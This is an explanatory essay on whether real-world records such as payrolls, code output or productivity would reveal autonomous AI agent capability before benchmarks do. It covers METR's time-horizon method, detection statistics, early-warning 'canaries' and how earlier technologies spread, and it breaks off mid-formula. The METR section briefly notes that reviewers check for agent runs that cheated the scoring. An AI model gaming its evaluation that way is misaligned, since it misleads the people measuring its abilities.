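# Real-World Signs of Autonomous AI Capability, and Whether They Come Before Benchmarks

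## Why a real-world sign might come before a test score

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a command line, with little or no human help between steps. Researchers mostly judge agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with scoring rules. Outside the laboratory, employers file payrolls, programmers publish code, security teams log break-ins, and governments count new businesses. If agents could do long and valuable work by themselves, some of these records would eventually change. It is an open question whether any of them would change soon enough to give warning before benchmark scores do.

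In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described an early 2026 experiment in which 16 agents running on the company's Claude model wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini set the task and did not actively step in while the agents worked in parallel on the same code. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in usage fees, they had 100,000 lines of code that could build the core of the Linux operating system for three families of processor.

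Cotra (2026) estimated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that projects like Carlini's compiler would take a person working alone many weeks or months. A leading benchmark of agent ability had just rated Anthropic's newest model at tasks of about 12 hours. Somebody who saw only the compiler would have rated the agents far higher than somebody who saw only the score. It is less clear who would have been closer to the truth, because Carlini chose the project as a stress test, and a compiler is unusually easy to specify and check. The C language has a written standard, and a simple test of the compiler is whether it can build Linux.

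Both observers would be trying to detect autonomous capability, the ability of AI agents to finish long, valuable tasks without a person guiding or repairing the work. A signature of this capability is a change in a real-world record that is more likely if the capability exists than if it does not. One compiler is only an anecdote, but a sudden rise in the number of large programs that very small teams ship would be a signature, provided nothing else explained it equally well.

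### From a capable model to a national statistic

A capability becomes visible in stages. First, a model can do a task, such as a small firm's monthly accounts, even if nobody has asked it to. Then a bookkeeper starts using it. Output rises if the bookkeeper takes on more clients, but stays flat if the saved hours go into checking the agent's work. Clients must also value the extra output, because they won't pay for accounts they don't trust. National statistics change last, and they combine so many firms that a large shift in one trade can be invisible in the total. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that economists who expect slow change cite electricity, television and computers, which all arrived without a visible jump in a growth rate of about 2% a year.

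Benchmarks measure the first stage directly, so they should change before signs from later stages. Payroll records or counts of new apps can change first only if something delays the test or the test measures the wrong thing. This could happen in four ways.

### Models the public cannot test

*Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarises Cotra's worry that a company could keep to itself a model strong enough to speed up its own research, while selling one only slightly better than its rivals' products. The leading company does this in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. The public chart from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would not include the withheld model. METR publishes an estimate only once a model is public, and it skips some releases, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In mid-2026 the chart lacked Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

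Outside testers sometimes get early access to a model. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. Those observations date from September 23, and METR posted them on November 9, almost seven weeks later. During a gap like that, the company can already use the model, and the resulting code or research could in principle reach the outside world before the scores do.

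### How METR measures a time horizon, and where the measurement gave out

Tests also run out of hard tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives MMLU, a broad knowledge exam from 2020, as a typical example. The best model scored 43.9% that year, and GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, which is roughly the maximum because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

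METR designed a measure that would not flatten in this way. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. To find it, METR pays software, machine-learning and security professionals to attempt self-contained tasks, over a hundred in all, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. (Where it has no reliable human times it uses expert estimates.) An agent then attempts every task six times, reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring, and METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task in human time, the fitted chance of success is

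p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is exactly one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the time horizon. The whole procedure takes at least one to two weeks.

People often misread the time horizon as how long an agent can run unattended, but agents usually finish a task much faster than a person would. An agent also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

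Estimating *h* precisely requires failures on long tasks, and by early 2026 these had become scarce. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) noted that its original tasks had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less. The suite contained 19 tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, but Cotra counted 14 that Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least some of the time. With so few clear failures, a very large horizon fits the data almost as well as a moderate one. METR's central estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR, who recalled the estimate as about 14.5 hours, told Lee that adding or dropping a single task could have moved it to something like eight or 20. On May 8 METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

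Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. Lee calculated that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and METR would have to find a programmer free for a month. METR eventually extended the suite. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). More than six months passed between the notice and the new suite. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, the pace Newsroom America gives for the original chart, it roughly tripled in that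 time, and a real-world sign had a fair chance of appearing first.

With the benchmark near its ceiling, real projects were already shaping forecasts. In January, Cotra had forecast a likely horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, after the Opus 4.6 result and projects like the compiler, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours on METR's kind of task. She also thought her colleagues at METR might struggle to build tasks that could measure horizons that long.

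Two statistical checks suggest putting more weight on METR's trend than on any one of its estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for them. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

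### Clean tasks and chosen moments

Test tasks are cleaner than real work, so they provide little evidence of when agents learn to cope with vague goals, missing background and other people. The first evidence of that may come from use, even though cleaner tasks also make scores too high, which by itself would make the benchmark sign come first. METR describes its own tasks as much cleaner than economically valuable labour, and found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

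Trials on real work show how wide the gap still is:

- Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two models that top its index of benchmark results.
- The Remote Labor Index uses finished freelance projects, from architecture to video, and human judges compare the agent's version with the one a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best agent at 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the index began.
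- OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, as Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported from company figures.

The OpenAI number looks low beside the roughly 12 hours METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at 80% reliability and found that those extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are unreliable because they depend on a chain of conversions between indices and Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, but the direction of the gap is probably right. Epoch AI found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies can train on them directly.

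Companies also choose when to publish scores, usually when they release a model. Mogensen and Stockton report that Cotra wants them to publish their best internal results on a fixed calendar instead. But companies control much of the real-world evidence too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Companies can therefore delay internal productivity figures as much as scores, but they don't have the same control over records that others keep, such as payroll filings.

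### The case that benchmarks should lead

A tester can run a benchmark on the day a model is finished. Real use takes longer because customers must first hear about the model, come to trust it and change their routines. For example, in January 2025 people were already arguing over the scores of OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) left open how the model would fare after a public release. METR added o3 to its chart that April.

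Benchmarks are also designed in ways that tend to put test scores ahead of real-world signs. One of the main researchers behind the time-horizon work wrote in a METR note (2026) that developers mostly write tasks which models cannot do yet but may manage within one or two years. The headline time horizon is also measured at 50% success, whereas some jobs are worth handing over only at 98% or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. A model could therefore reach 50% long before any employer wanted to rely on it.

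This seems right as a default, except when the relevant work has no good test or when the people using a model are also the ones withholding it.

### Productivity and delegated decisions

Cotra argues for looking past benchmarks mainly because she finds real-world evidence more trustworthy. Benchmark scores come from contained tasks, so she wants some real-world measure before anyone sounds an alarm, and for her the ultimate one is "just observed productivity". This makes productivity a confirmation of what scores suggest rather than an early warning. Productivity gains could still come before scores inside an AI company, where staff use a model before the public does. Cotra cares most about productivity there, because faster AI research would speed up further research.

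She is also unimpressed by boasts about the share of code that AI writes. Mogensen and Stockton report that she would rather know what fraction of a company's code changes were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI, and more broadly how much higher-level decision-making the company hands over in practice. A company that lets agents approve each other's work suffers the consequences of their mistakes, so its choice to do so provides evidence that a test score doesn't. But the choice could also reflect haste, since a company in a race might drop human review before the agents were reliable enough.

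On this measure, OpenAI had made only partial progress by September 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

### Newman's list, nearly two years on

Newman wanted to tell a fast path to artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a slow one, taking AGI to mean AI that can cost-effectively replace people at more than 95% of economic activity. He thought the most important question was how far AI was speeding up AI research, and doubted that anyone outside the leading companies would be able to see the answer. So he listed things the public could watch. On the fast path he expected major progress on many of them in 2025 and on more or less all of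 them in 2026. By December 2026 the main items stand roughly like this:

- Sustained progress in reasoning, possibly up to superhuman scores on very difficult tests. This has happened. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.
- A larger model that improves on many fronts at once, preferably before the end of 2025, and data-centre spending that keeps growing geometrically. The model seems to have come, about nine months late. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra partly to heavy investment in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, called it the first model from Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, so the money was evidently still flowing.
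- AI breaking out of the chat window. This has partly happened: GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records and install software, according to OpenAI. Newman's example was harder. He imagined an AI drafting a company's next marketing campaign after digging through its internal files, and Hong's results at Epoch suggest that work of this sort still falls short.
- Real use for progressively longer tasks. This has happened inside OpenAI, on the evidence of its research intern.
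- Reasoning that extends to problems without clear right answers. Mostly it has not. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, as Newsroom America relayed.

Newman's other items are harder to score. They include resistance to scams and trickery, adoption beyond enthusiasts, and yearly breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning models, ideally including one that lets a model keep learning as it works.

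The clearest success on the list is a benchmark score, and the clearest failure involves work that is hard to test at all. This fits the view that benchmarks come first wherever a good one exists. Newman also cautioned against reading too much into a missing sign, because regulation and entrenched interests could hold back adoption across the economy while AI kept improving, perhaps until it became so superhuman that firms had strong reasons to get around the barriers. He made an exception for inertia. A sufficiently flexible agent should adapt to an office's existing habits much as a new hire does, so if inertia kept agents out, he would take that as a hint that they were not yet very capable.

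## How to tell a real signal from noise

Newman listed what to watch but did not settle how large a change should count. The size matters because records constantly show noise, meaning changes that have nothing to do with autonomous capability, such as a dip in app releases over the holidays or a burst of new businesses after a tax cut. A false alarm is a signal that crosses its warning level when the capability is absent.

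Records also lag behind the use of a new capability, for two reasons. The response delay is the time between a capability coming into use and the record starting to change. For example, a firm that gives its invoices to an agent in March might not shrink its payroll until a clerk quits in the summer. The reporting delay is the time between the record changing and the public being able to see it. This delay is short for the US unemployment rate, because the government usually publishes each month's figure in the first week of the next month. It has no upper limit for a company's internal productivity figures, because the company may never publish them.

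The lead time is how long before a benchmark shows a capability the public can read its signature. It is negative if the benchmark comes first. Counting in months from the moment the capability comes into use,

lead time = b − (r + d + p)

where *b* is the month in which a benchmark shows the capability, *r* is the response delay, *p* is the reporting delay, and *d* is the extra wait until the change stands out from the noise. Observers can shorten *d* by lowering the warning level, but then they get more false alarms.

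### A worked example

Suppose a monthly record has no trend, and its noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two months in three fall within 2 points of the usual level. Agents then start to push the record up by 0.5 points a month. The effect alone would trip an alarm set two standard deviations (4 points) above the usual level in month 8, and one set three standard deviations (6 points) above it in month 12. Noise will often trip the alarms sooner. The first has an even chance of going off by month 6, and the second by month 9.

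Now suppose there is no effect at all. If the noise follows a bell curve and each month is independent of the last, a month has a 2.3% chance of landing above 4 points and a 0.13% chance of landing above 6. Over 24 months the chance of at least one false alarm at the looser level is

1 − (1 − 0.0228)^24 ≈ 42%

and at the stricter level it is about 3%. Four more months of waiting therefore buy a lot of reliability.

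Watching more records makes false alarms more likely. Someone who follows ten independent records for two years has a 99.6% chance of at least one false alarm at the looser level, and a 28% chance even at the stricter level. Anyone looking for signs of autonomous AI has this problem, because there are dozens of plausible records and people tend to notice one only after it has jumped.

With a response delay of two months and a reporting delay of one, the public could read the looser alarm in month 11 and the stricter one in month 15. METR took just over six months to extend its task suite after warning that its measurements of long time horizons had become unreliable, so a record like this would have come too late to cover that period. A steeper effect could have been readable in time. At 2 points a month, the effect reaches the stricter level in month 3 and the public can read it in month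 6.

### The same trade-off in recession dating

Economists have worked on this problem for decades because people want to know early when a recession has started. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) officially declares recessions, and it deliberately waits until it is sure. Since 1978 it has announced them an average of 6.3 months after they began, and it took 11 months to announce the one that began in January 2008.

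Michaillat (2025), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, tried to detect recessions sooner than the NBER committee using only unemployment and job vacancies, two series that statisticians barely revise. The algorithm filters and combines them into 95,832 indicators and keeps the 1,028 that identify every recession since 1929 without error. Each indicator has a lower threshold, where the probability of a recession rises above zero, and an upper one, where it reaches 100%. Michaillat then replayed the six recessions since 1978, giving the algorithm only the data available before each one. The early warning came 5.2 months ahead of the NBER on average. The final warning came 4.8 months after the recession began, only about a month and a half ahead of the committee. The algorithm also raised one false alarm, over the labour-market slowdown of 2023–2024.

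All 1,028 indicators fit the past perfectly, so Michaillat tested 34 ways of choosing among them on episodes the algorithm had not yet seen. Choosing the indicators whose early warnings came soonest worked worst, and choosing the one whose final warnings came soonest worked best. A rule that would have caught every past recession very early was probably fast partly through coincidences that won't recur. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) contains an extreme case. The most precise rule was off by 0.06 months on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7 months. The rule with the most anticipation went off 208.5 months early on average, more than 17 years, which is too early to count as detecting a recession.

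Michaillat had 15 recessions to learn from, but AI forecasters have no earlier arrivals of autonomous capability. Anyone who trusts an indicator because it rose just before some AI milestone is therefore generalising from a single case.

Another method from this literature should transfer better. The rule in *Has the Recession Started?* (2024) takes the smaller of an unemployment indicator and a vacancy indicator, so it raises an alarm only if both have moved. Because their random blips come at different times, the threshold can be lower without causing more false alarms. In the worked example, requiring two independent records to exceed about 1.8 standard deviations in the same month gives the same 3% false-alarm rate as requiring one record to exceed three. If agents push both records up equally, the pair is more likely than not to be above its threshold in month 10, while the single record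 reaches even odds only in month 12. The method works only if the noise in the two records is independent. Payrolls at software firms and counts of new software businesses both respond to interest rates, so a joint move would be weaker evidence than it looks.

### Adding up small deviations

A single-month alarm ignores everything that happened in earlier months. If a record has been slightly high for ten months in a row, no month may stand out, although the run as a whole is very unlikely to be chance. The standard method for detecting a slow drift is the cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total of the deviations:

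S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), starting from S_0 = 0

Here *x_t* is how far this month's figure lies above the usual level. Subtracting the allowance *k* every month makes the total fall when nothing is happening. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the total from going negative during a long quiet spell, which would delay detection of a real rise. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a chosen level *h*, and a higher *h* means fewer false alarms but slower detection. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting *k* at half the size of the shift one wants to catch. Moustakides proved in 1986 that, with this choice, no other method with the same rate of false alarms detects a shift of that size faster on average.

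A cumulative sum improves most on a simple alarm when the shift is small. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, it takes 38 observations on average to detect a lasting shift of half a standard deviation, whereas an alarm at three standard deviations takes 155. It also has fewer false alarms, one in 465 observations against one in 370. The simple alarm is slightly faster for a sudden jump of three standard deviations, so engineers often run both. In monthly data, though, 38 observations is more than three years, and no method will find a small shift quickly.

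The effect in the worked example keeps growing, which makes it easier to detect. With *k* at 1 point, *h* at 10 and no noise, the running total stays at zero for two months, then goes to 0.5, 1.5, 3, 5 and 7.5, and passes the warning level at 10.5 in month 8. That is as early as the looser alarm, yet the chance of a false alarm over 24 months is below 3%. Without noise, the running total is four months faster than the stricter alarm, but its advantage is smaller in practice because chance upward swings speed up a single-month alarm more than they do a running total.

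These figures assume that the observer knows the usual level and that each month's noise is independent of the last. Economic records often break the second assumption, since a high month tends to follow a high month. Bourazas describes a chart designed to raise a false alarm every 200 observations. If half of each deviation carries over into the next observation, it raises one every 38. The usual remedy is to model the carry-over and run the cumulative sum on what is left. Not knowing the usual level is harder to correct for. Counts of apps or scientific papers were rising long before agents existed, so an observer has to guess how fast they would have risen without them, and an error in that guess accumulates in the cumulative sum just as a real effect would.

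### How far one signal should move a forecast

An alarm that isn't noise can still have a cause other than agents. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that the capability exists at 10%, and thinks a certain signal would appear 80% of the time if it exists and 30% of the time if it doesn't. Once the signal appears, the chance becomes

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.08 / 0.35 ≈ 23%

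So the probability more than doubles, but the capability is still unlikely. A second signal of the same strength would raise the probability to 44%, and a third to 68%, provided each could be wrong for separate reasons. If the signal has had time to appear and hasn't, the forecaster should lower the probability from 10% to about 3%. During the response delay, the signal is about equally likely to be missing whether or not the capability exists, so the forecast should hardly change.

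The 30% includes both noise and rival causes, and a stricter alarm reduces only the noise. If noise were the only rival explanation in the worked example, the looser alarm would raise a 10% forecast to 21% and the stricter one would raise it to 78%. But a rise in interest rates that freezes hiring will set off even the strictest alarm, just as agents would. To rule that out, researchers need to compare, for instance, firms that use agents with similar firms that don't.

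### Why some records barely move

The size of a signal also depends on where in a chain of work the record sits. Most valuable work passes through several steps, and a weak link is a slow step, usually human, that limits total output however fast the other steps become. Economists have used models of weak links to argue that bottlenecks will hold back the productivity gains from AI, as *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) recounts. The usual formula has a constant elasticity of substitution. For two equally important steps it is

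Y = (½·A^ρ + ½·H^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where *Y* is final output, *A* is the output of the automated step, and *H* is the output of the human step. The elasticity σ measures how easily more of one step makes up for a shortage of the other. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) applies the same kind of formula to a whole economy and assumes an elasticity between 0 and 1, which keeps the work that nobody has automated a bottleneck even when the automated tasks become far more productive.

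Suppose agents write a software team's code and people review it, with the amounts of code and review both starting at 1. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, ρ is −3. If the agents double the amount of code, final output is (½ × 2^−3 + ½)^(−1/3), or about 1.21, a rise of 21%. A tenfold increase in code raises final output by about 26%, and so would unlimited code, because output is then limited by review.

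A count of lines of code would therefore rise by 900% while a count of finished products rose by 26%. If both counts had noise of 10%, the first rise would be obvious, and the second would fall between the looser and the stricter alarm of the worked example. Records near the automated step move more than records near final value. Records near final value also make it hard to distinguish a good agent from a much better one, because going from double to tenfold code output adds only about five points. A large move in these records is more informative. In this example, a rise well beyond 26% would mean that review had sped up or taken on more people, which could happen if agents' work needed no checking.

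The result depends heavily on the elasticity. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cites estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour in the US economy. In the two-step example, final output could rise by at most 76% at 0.45 and roughly a hundredfold at 0.87. Writing and reviewing code may be harder to substitute for each other than capital and labour are, which would lower this limit.

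The example also assumes a fixed number of reviewers. If everyone who used to write code moved into review and doubled review capacity, unlimited code would raise final output to about 2.5 times its starting level. But people take time to retrain, so the fixed assumption is the better guide to the first months, the period that matters for early warning.

### Choosing signs from a causal map

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a way to decide what to watch in the first place. They named it after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. It starts from an event that somebody cares about and has three steps:

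1. Ask experts which milestones lie on the way to the event. The questions should stay within what each person knows, so a machine-learning researcher describes the limits of the methods they use daily, and a psychologist describes human abilities that machines lack. The organisers then turn each limitation into a milestone.
2. Have the experts draw a causal map. An arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first allows further progress on the second.
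3. Pick the milestones with many outgoing arrows, or those that are the only route to something important. These are the canaries.

One of their illustrations concerns the manipulation of voters. The people who run online influence campaigns might report that targets drop out of a conversation once they realise they are talking to a bot. Language ability would then be the bottleneck, and progress in a skill such as detecting a writer's mood could be a canary. The other illustration concerns AI that matches an average adult on the abilities that economically relevant tasks require. From interviews with 25 experts, Cremer and Whittlestone drew a map and found three candidates:

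- representations that break an input into abstract parts which the system can recombine
- flexible memory
- the ability to reason about things that are not directly visible, such as another person's intentions

They drew this map by themselves and called it far from definitive. Its canaries (early warning signs) are also hard to date. It would be hard to name the month when models acquired flexible memory, whereas benchmark scores and payroll figures have dates.

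The method looks more promising if it starts with a capability and maps the records that capability would change. For example, if companies let agents merge code without human review, reviewers would no longer be the bottleneck, small teams would ship more large programs, and new firms would need fewer staff. The later changes all depend on companies dropping review, so that is the natural early sign to watch for. It is also close to what Cotra said she would like companies to disclose.

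Cremer and Whittlestone favour a low threshold for calling something a canary, because missing a warning is worse than doing a little unnecessary monitoring. That is sensible for deciding what to monitor, but not for deciding when a government should act. Ten noisy records often produce a false alarm, so two thresholds like Michaillat's seem better. Cremer and Whittlestone also acknowledge that their method assumes some time between the canary and the event. A canary could sometimes unlock progress so fast that the warning would be useless, even with an accurate map.

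### Whether people would agree that the alarm had gone off

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, doubted that any sign would settle whether AGI was near before it was too late. He cited a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, and students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference reported it 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thought people feared looking panicky. He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing. He expected no such alarm for AGI, only signs that were "always going to be arguable".

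His case is partly historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. If the people doing the work could be this wrong about how close it was, outsiders were unlikely to predict it better.

He also pointed to a selection effect that applies to real-world signs. The first impressive tasks that machines manage will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess was easier than they had thought. Carlini's compiler may likewise show, in part, that writing a compiler is easier than people thought.

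Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts replied that real fire alarms don't work like this. Grace (2021) described a filmed rerun of the experiment in which the person sitting among actors stayed put even though an alarm also rang. She thought alarms work because they wake people who are asleep, the noise is unbearable, and in schools and dormitories somebody in authority will be angry with anyone who stays. Concern about a danger usually builds gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people are willing to look foolish early. She gave the ozone hole and recombinant DNA as cases where people acted without a single decisive moment. She thought it would be a mistake to conclude that the evidence will look equally unclear right up to the end, and that people should keep reading it while correcting for a bias towards nonchalance.

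A LessWrong commenter on Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* objected that the two positions are compatible. Alarms may be rare for most dangers, and that may be the problem, because nobody has paid to set up a way of creating common knowledge. This seems right, and Grace's essay supports it, since she stressed that people build fire alarms.

The arithmetic of updating supports Yudkowsky's view that forecasters won't spontaneously agree. A sceptic who thinks the signal in the earlier example would appear 70% of the time without the capability, instead of 30%, raises their probability that the capability exists from 10% to only 11%. The sceptic and the forecaster in that example have both reasoned correctly from the same data. Better data on the rise won't bring their estimates together unless it also changes their minds about what else could have caused it.

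But institutions can produce agreement that evidence alone doesn't. The NBER committee is roughly an example of a deliberately built alarm. It is slow, but its recession dates become the official chronology. Grace noted that a person who writes a cautious policy long before an emergency, and at a distance from it, doesn't look frightened. For AI, that would mean publishing the record to be watched, the warning level and the planned response before the data arrive. Newman did part of this in January 2025, when he attached years to his list.

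## How long earlier technologies took to show up in the records

A missing sign is evidence against a capability only once the response delay has passed, so a forecaster needs some idea of how long the delay usually lasts. The best-studied cases are steam, electricity and computing. Economists call them general-purpose technologies, because people used them across the economy and kept improving them. They all spread slowly at first. (Diffusion is the economists' word for the spread of a technology into use, as distinct from its invention or improvement.)

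### Steam

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker from 1760 to 1910. For engines in mines and factories the calculation is

contribution = s × g + c

where *s* is the share of national income earned by steam engines, *g* is the yearly growth of steam horsepower per worker, and *c* is the yearly saving from cheaper steam power, as a share of GDP. Between 1850 and 1870 the share was 1.2% and horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year, which gives 0.06 percentage points. Cheaper power added another 0.06. Between 1760 and 1800 horsepower per worker had grown almost as fast, at 4.3% a year, but the share was only 0.1%, so the whole contribution came to about 0.01 points.

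With railways included, steam contributed 0.02 points a year between 1800 and 1830, 0.20 between 1830 and 1850, and 0.38 at its peak between 1850 and 1870. Crafts put the delay after Watt's engine at about 80 years. In the journal version, Crafts (2004) dated the peak to about a hundred years after the invention.

Horsepower was the measure closest to the technology and had a short response delay, so a simple count of it would have revealed steam much sooner. Britain had 5,000 steam horsepower in 1760, 35,000 in 1800 and 160,000 in 1830, when steam power equalled water power. But the reporting delay was very long, because nobody published such a count at the time. Official factory returns began only in 1838, and the figures Crafts relied on come from a 1979 doctoral thesis.

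Much of the 80-year delay was also a wait for a better engine. The engines before Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal to do work that Watt's did with 12.5. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds in the middle of the nineteenth century, and to 2 pounds by the early twentieth. In a Manchester textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and £8 by 1870. Mill owners who stayed with water in 1820 were often making the right choice, so their habits don't explain the whole delay.

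Railways showed up in the statistics faster. Britain's first major line opened in 1830, and railways added 0.16 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next two decades. Nearly all of that came from building more railway rather than running it more efficiently. By 1855, railway capital was worth 30% of annual GDP. A new technology can therefore show up in national figures within 20 years, but this may require enormous investment.

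### Electricity

Thomas Edison invented a working electric lamp in 1879, and a large central power station opened at Pearl Street in New York in 1882, but factories adopted electricity slowly. According to Devine (1983), steam engines still provided around 80% of the capacity for driving American machinery at the turn of the century. Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920, and in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used electric motors, they provided about 78% of that capacity.

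The productivity gains came towards the end of this period. Manufacturing productivity grew faster after the First World War in 13 of 14 major industrial groups, so luck in one or two industries can't easily explain the change. The usual estimate is that electricity's main boost to American growth came about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. It comes from the economic historian Paul David, who compared the electric dynamo with the computer around 1990.

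The 40-year figure depends on the starting date. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) counts from when a technology reaches 1% of use in the median industry. For electricity, measured by its share of factory horsepower, that was 1894. For computing, measured by its share of the capital stock, it was 1971, the year Intel invented the microprocessor. Productivity growth picked up from about 1918, so by this count electricity's delay was 24 years. Both ways of counting are reasonable. A similar estimate for AI agents could start from the first neural networks, the release of ChatGPT in 2022, or the first agents that firms found worth paying for, and each choice gives a very different forecast.

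### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics, an observation that became known as the Solow paradox. American output per hour grew by 1.36% a year from 1974 to 1990, 1.54% from 1991 to 1995, and 2.43% from 1996 to 2001. Computers therefore seemed to show up in the statistics about 25 years after the microprocessor was introduced.

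The breakdown behind these totals makes the delay look shorter. Crafts used estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve, who separated the contribution of computers, software and telecommunications equipment from everything else:

| Period | Growth in output per hour (% a year) | Part from computing and telecoms (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1990 | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| 1991–1995 | 1.54 | 0.87 |
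| 1996–2001 | 2.43 | 1.79 |

Computing already accounted for half of productivity growth in the period when Solow made the remark, but the effect was hidden because the rest of the economy contributed little and total growth was low. Between the last two periods, computing's contribution rose by 0.92 points, slightly more than the 0.89-point rise in total productivity growth. Crafts thought the delay had been fairly short by historical standards and suggested that "perhaps the true paradox is that so much was expected".

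These estimates don't show how fast productivity would have grown without computers, because firms might have spent the same money on other useful equipment. They also depend on how American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which Crafts estimated adds nearly 0.2 points to computing's contribution compared with traditional methods. Without the adjustment, the figure for 1974 to 1990 would be about 0.5 points, still higher than steam's contribution in its best decades.

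A flat national total is therefore weak evidence that autonomous capability is absent. The breakdown was much more informative, but it was possible only because statisticians had counted investment in computers separately. To do the same for agents, they would need a separate count of what firms spend on them.

### When countries start using a technology

Productivity gains come last, after a technology has come into use, and that step alone has often taken decades. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covered 15 technologies in 166 countries and estimated that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention, with newer technologies adopted faster than older ones. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the work to 31 technologies, including mobile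 networks and renewable energy, and estimated an average of 41 years.

Neither team usually had a record of the year in which a country first used a technology. They inferred it from the shape of later growth. In simplified form, the curve for one technology in one country is

y = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

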